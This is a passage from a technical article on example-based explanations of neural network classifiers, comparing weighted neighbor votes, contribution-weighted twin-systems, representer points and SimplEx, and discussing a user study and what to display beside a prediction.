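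The raw weights also show when a vote has weak support. For a title about Drupal, a website system, the three closest training titles all had weights of 0.994 and the correct label. For a title about saving data from an "editable division", the closest three had weights of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13 and three different labels, all wrong. Dividing by the total weight hides this difference, because the shares add up to 1 however far away the examples are.

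The weighted vote doesn't explain why the network placed these examples near the input, because that placement depends on all the earlier layers, which remain hard to interpret.

### Searching by contribution to the head's score

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, leave the network alone and compare each feature's contribution to the head's score:

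contribution of feature j to class c = h_j × w_cj

The COLE method finds the training examples whose feature contributions are closest to the input's. A feature that the head ignores has a weight of zero, so it can't affect the distance. For networks with several layers, COLE estimates the contributions with methods such as DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the layers.

In a comparison of seven ways of weighting the neighbor search, COLE found neighbors whose predictions best matched the network's. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reports that DeepLIFT was the best choice for both simple perceptrons and convolutional networks. The network keeps its accuracy, but contributions must be computed for the training set and for each new input.

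Keane and colleagues take the closer match as credible evidence that the neighbor search has captured the network's decision process. The strength of this evidence depends on a detail of the calculation, which the blurry digit illustrates. The head's weights for class 4 are (1, 0), so the digit's contributions to its predicted class are (2.0, 0).

| Training image | Label | Distance, using class 4's weights for every image | Distance, using the weights of each image's own predicted class |
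|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| B | 9 | 0.0 | 2.76 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| D | 9 | 0.5 | 2.56 |
| E | 4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

When every image gets class 4's weights, the vote among the five is still three to two for 9. When each image gets the weights of its own predicted class, both 4s move far ahead of the 9s, even though the network and training data haven't changed. The search then works much like a same-class filter, so a high agreement rate partly results from how the search computes distance. A developer who uses contributions should state which class's weights the stored examples get, and also report the plain search's agreement rate.

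The examples from such a search depend on the head, which is an improvement on a plain distance search, but the head doesn't use them to compute its answer. Keane and Kenny describe a network that classified a 6 as a 0, with neighbors that were zeros resembling a cursive 6. They conclude that the network had learned this mistake from those zeros. This is plausible, but testing it would require removing those zeros from the training data and retraining the network.

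### Writing the head's score as a sum over examples

Under one condition, the head's score is already an exact sum over the training set. The method known as representer points uses this sum as the explanation. The condition is that training minimized the average cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the head's squared weights, and continued until the gradient for those weights was zero. With n training examples, setting the gradient for w_c to zero gives

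w_c = Σ_i α_ic h_i, where α_ic = (y_ic − P(c | x_i)) / (2λn)

Taking the dot product of both sides with h turns this into a sum for the score:

w_c · h = Σ_i α_ic (h_i · h)

If the head's biases are not penalized, b_c stays outside the sum. The numerator of α_ic is the same residual ResMem uses, so an example the network fits perfectly contributes nothing. The largest contributions tend to come from examples the network fits poorly or that have long vectors.

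These examples need not be neighbors of the input. Suppose the training set has one example of class A at 1 and one of class B at −1, the head has no biases, and λ is about 0.06. Training gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and each example gets a probability of 0.88 for its own class. For class A, α is 0.5 for the first example and −0.5 for the second. An input at 0.5 has a score of 0.5 for A, and each example contributes 0.25 of it. The class B example is three times as far from the input as the class A example but contributes the same amount, because it pushed A's weight in the same direction.

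Many networks don't meet the condition, since developers often stop training early or use no penalty on the weights. A developer can check by computing the sum for a few hundred inputs and comparing it with the head's actual scores. If they differ, developers usually retrain only the last layer, with the penalty, until it converges. This takes little compute because the representations stay fixed. The sum then describes the retrained head exactly, but the developer also needs to measure how often that head agrees with the old one. Deploying the retrained head removes any gap between the head the sum describes and the head in use, though it may change accuracy slightly.

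With tens of thousands of training examples, the five largest terms may be a small part of the total. Positive and negative terms also cancel, so a percentage can be misleading. Printing the sum of the displayed terms next to the full score is clearer.

### Rebuilding the representation from examples

SimplEx explains the vector that the head receives. It takes a chosen set of examples, called the corpus, and looks for the weighted average of their representations that comes closest to the input's:

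minimize ‖h − Σ_i v_i h_i‖, with every v_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i v_i = 1

Whatever the average can't reproduce is the remainder, r = h − Σ_i v_i h_i. At the last hidden layer, this also gives an exact account of the logits, because the head is linear:

z_c(h) = Σ_i v_i z_c(h_i) + w_c · r

The last term is the part of the logit that the weighted examples do not account for. If a digit had the representation (3.0, 1.6) and the corpus were images A to E, the closest average would be image E alone, at (2.6, 1.6). E's logit for class 4 is 2.6 and the digit's is 3.0, so the remainder contributes 0.4. A developer should report the remainder in logits as well as in length, since a short remainder can still matter if it lies in a direction the head uses. The formula does not hold at earlier layers, so there a developer has to measure fidelity by passing the rebuilt vector through the rest of the network and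 comparing the outputs.

The blurry digit at (2.0, 1.6) lies on the line between images C and D, so 56% of C plus 44% of D reproduces it with no remainder. C is a 4 and D is a 9, so this mixture puts most of its weight on a 4, in agreement with the head. A mixture of 45% E and 55% D reproduces the digit just as well but puts most of its weight on a 9. Both mixtures give the correct logits, so the labels in a mixture are weak evidence about the answer, even when the remainder is zero. Several mixtures can fit equally well whenever the corpus has more examples than the representation needs. Preferring mixtures with fewer examples doesn't always single one out, since both of these use two.

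SimplEx needs no retraining, only a small optimization for each input. But if the corpus contains only examples of the predicted class, the mixture can't show that the input also resembles another class.

### Closeness to the output and resemblance

A neighbor search closer to the output usually agrees with the head more often, but it compares less information. Suppose two features contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to a class score for one input, and 0.5 and 1.5 for another. Both inputs get a score of 2. A search by contribution places them 1.41 apart, while a search by that score treats them as identical.

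The softmax output discards even more information. A confident network gives nearly every cat a probability close to 1 for "cat", so a photograph of a black kitten on a sofa could have a ginger cat in a tree as its nearest neighbor. The labels would match, as they nearly always did when agreement was measured after the softmax, but the user would learn only that the network also classifies another cat with high confidence.

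Maximizing agreement is therefore a bad way to choose which layer to search for neighbors. A better rule is to set the lowest acceptable agreement rate, then search as far from the output as that rate allows. If only the softmax output reaches that rate, the neighbors add little to the predicted label, and the developer might do better to leave them out.

### What users do with examples beside a wrong answer

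*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), one of the few controlled studies of how people respond to such examples, reports two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants saw a handwritten digit with a network's classification of it and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. Some also saw the three nearest training images from a twin-system that weights its search by the network's features. The others saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

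People judged the network's errors to be slightly less wrong when they saw the examples. The average rating of its errors was 1.82 with examples and 1.62 without them in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. The examples barely changed ratings of correct classifications or trust in the system. Trust depended on how many errors people saw, and it was lower once errors made up more than about 4% of the items.

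The effect is small, and ratings below 2 mean people still recognized most of the errors. But almost anyone can read a digit without help. A user who can't judge the answer independently, such as a patient looking at a scan, may rely on the examples much more, though the experiments don't test this.

A search that favors the predicted class tends to return examples that support the network's error. When the network classifies a 6 as a 0, the search would show users zeros beside it, even if most of the closest training images were 6s. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples show the network working consistently from misleading training data, which would make an error more understandable. That would be reasonable if the examples represented the data near the input, but examples from such a search may not.

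### What to display

A display needs four items to avoid giving that impression:

- the label that the system acts on
- the neighbor vote as a count for each class, taken before any filter
- a visible flag when the vote and the label differ
- a sentence that says which classifier the examples describe

The flag should prompt the user to check the answer but not recommend the vote's class, because that class is right in only 140 of the 400 divergences in the constructed table.

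The sentence depends on how the system uses the examples. These versions are for the blurry digit.

| System | Sentence beside the examples |
|---|---|
| The head decides, with a plain neighbor search | The network's answer is 4. Three of the five most similar training images are 9s. The network did not use these images to choose its answer. |
| Back-off | The network gave its top answer, 4, a probability of only 46%, so similar training images decided the answer: 9. |
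| ResMem | The network alone would have answered 4. A correction based on its errors on similar images changed the answer to 9. |
| Deep weighted averaging | The answer is the class with the most weight among all training images. The images shown hold this share of the total weight. |
| Contribution-weighted search | The network's answer is 4. These images have similar values in the features that counted toward that answer. |
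| Representer points | These training images added most to the network's score for 4. They may not resemble this digit. |
| SimplEx | A mixture of these two images, a 4 and a 9, matches the network's representation of this digit. Other mixtures may match it equally well. |

Ford and colleagues did not test a vote count or a flag, so their study can't show whether either one helps. A developer could test this by showing one group the label and the examples, and another group the same display with the count and the flag added. The test should measure both how many of the network's errors each group accepts and how many of its correct answers each group rejects, because a flag that makes people doubt every answer would also reduce accepted errors.
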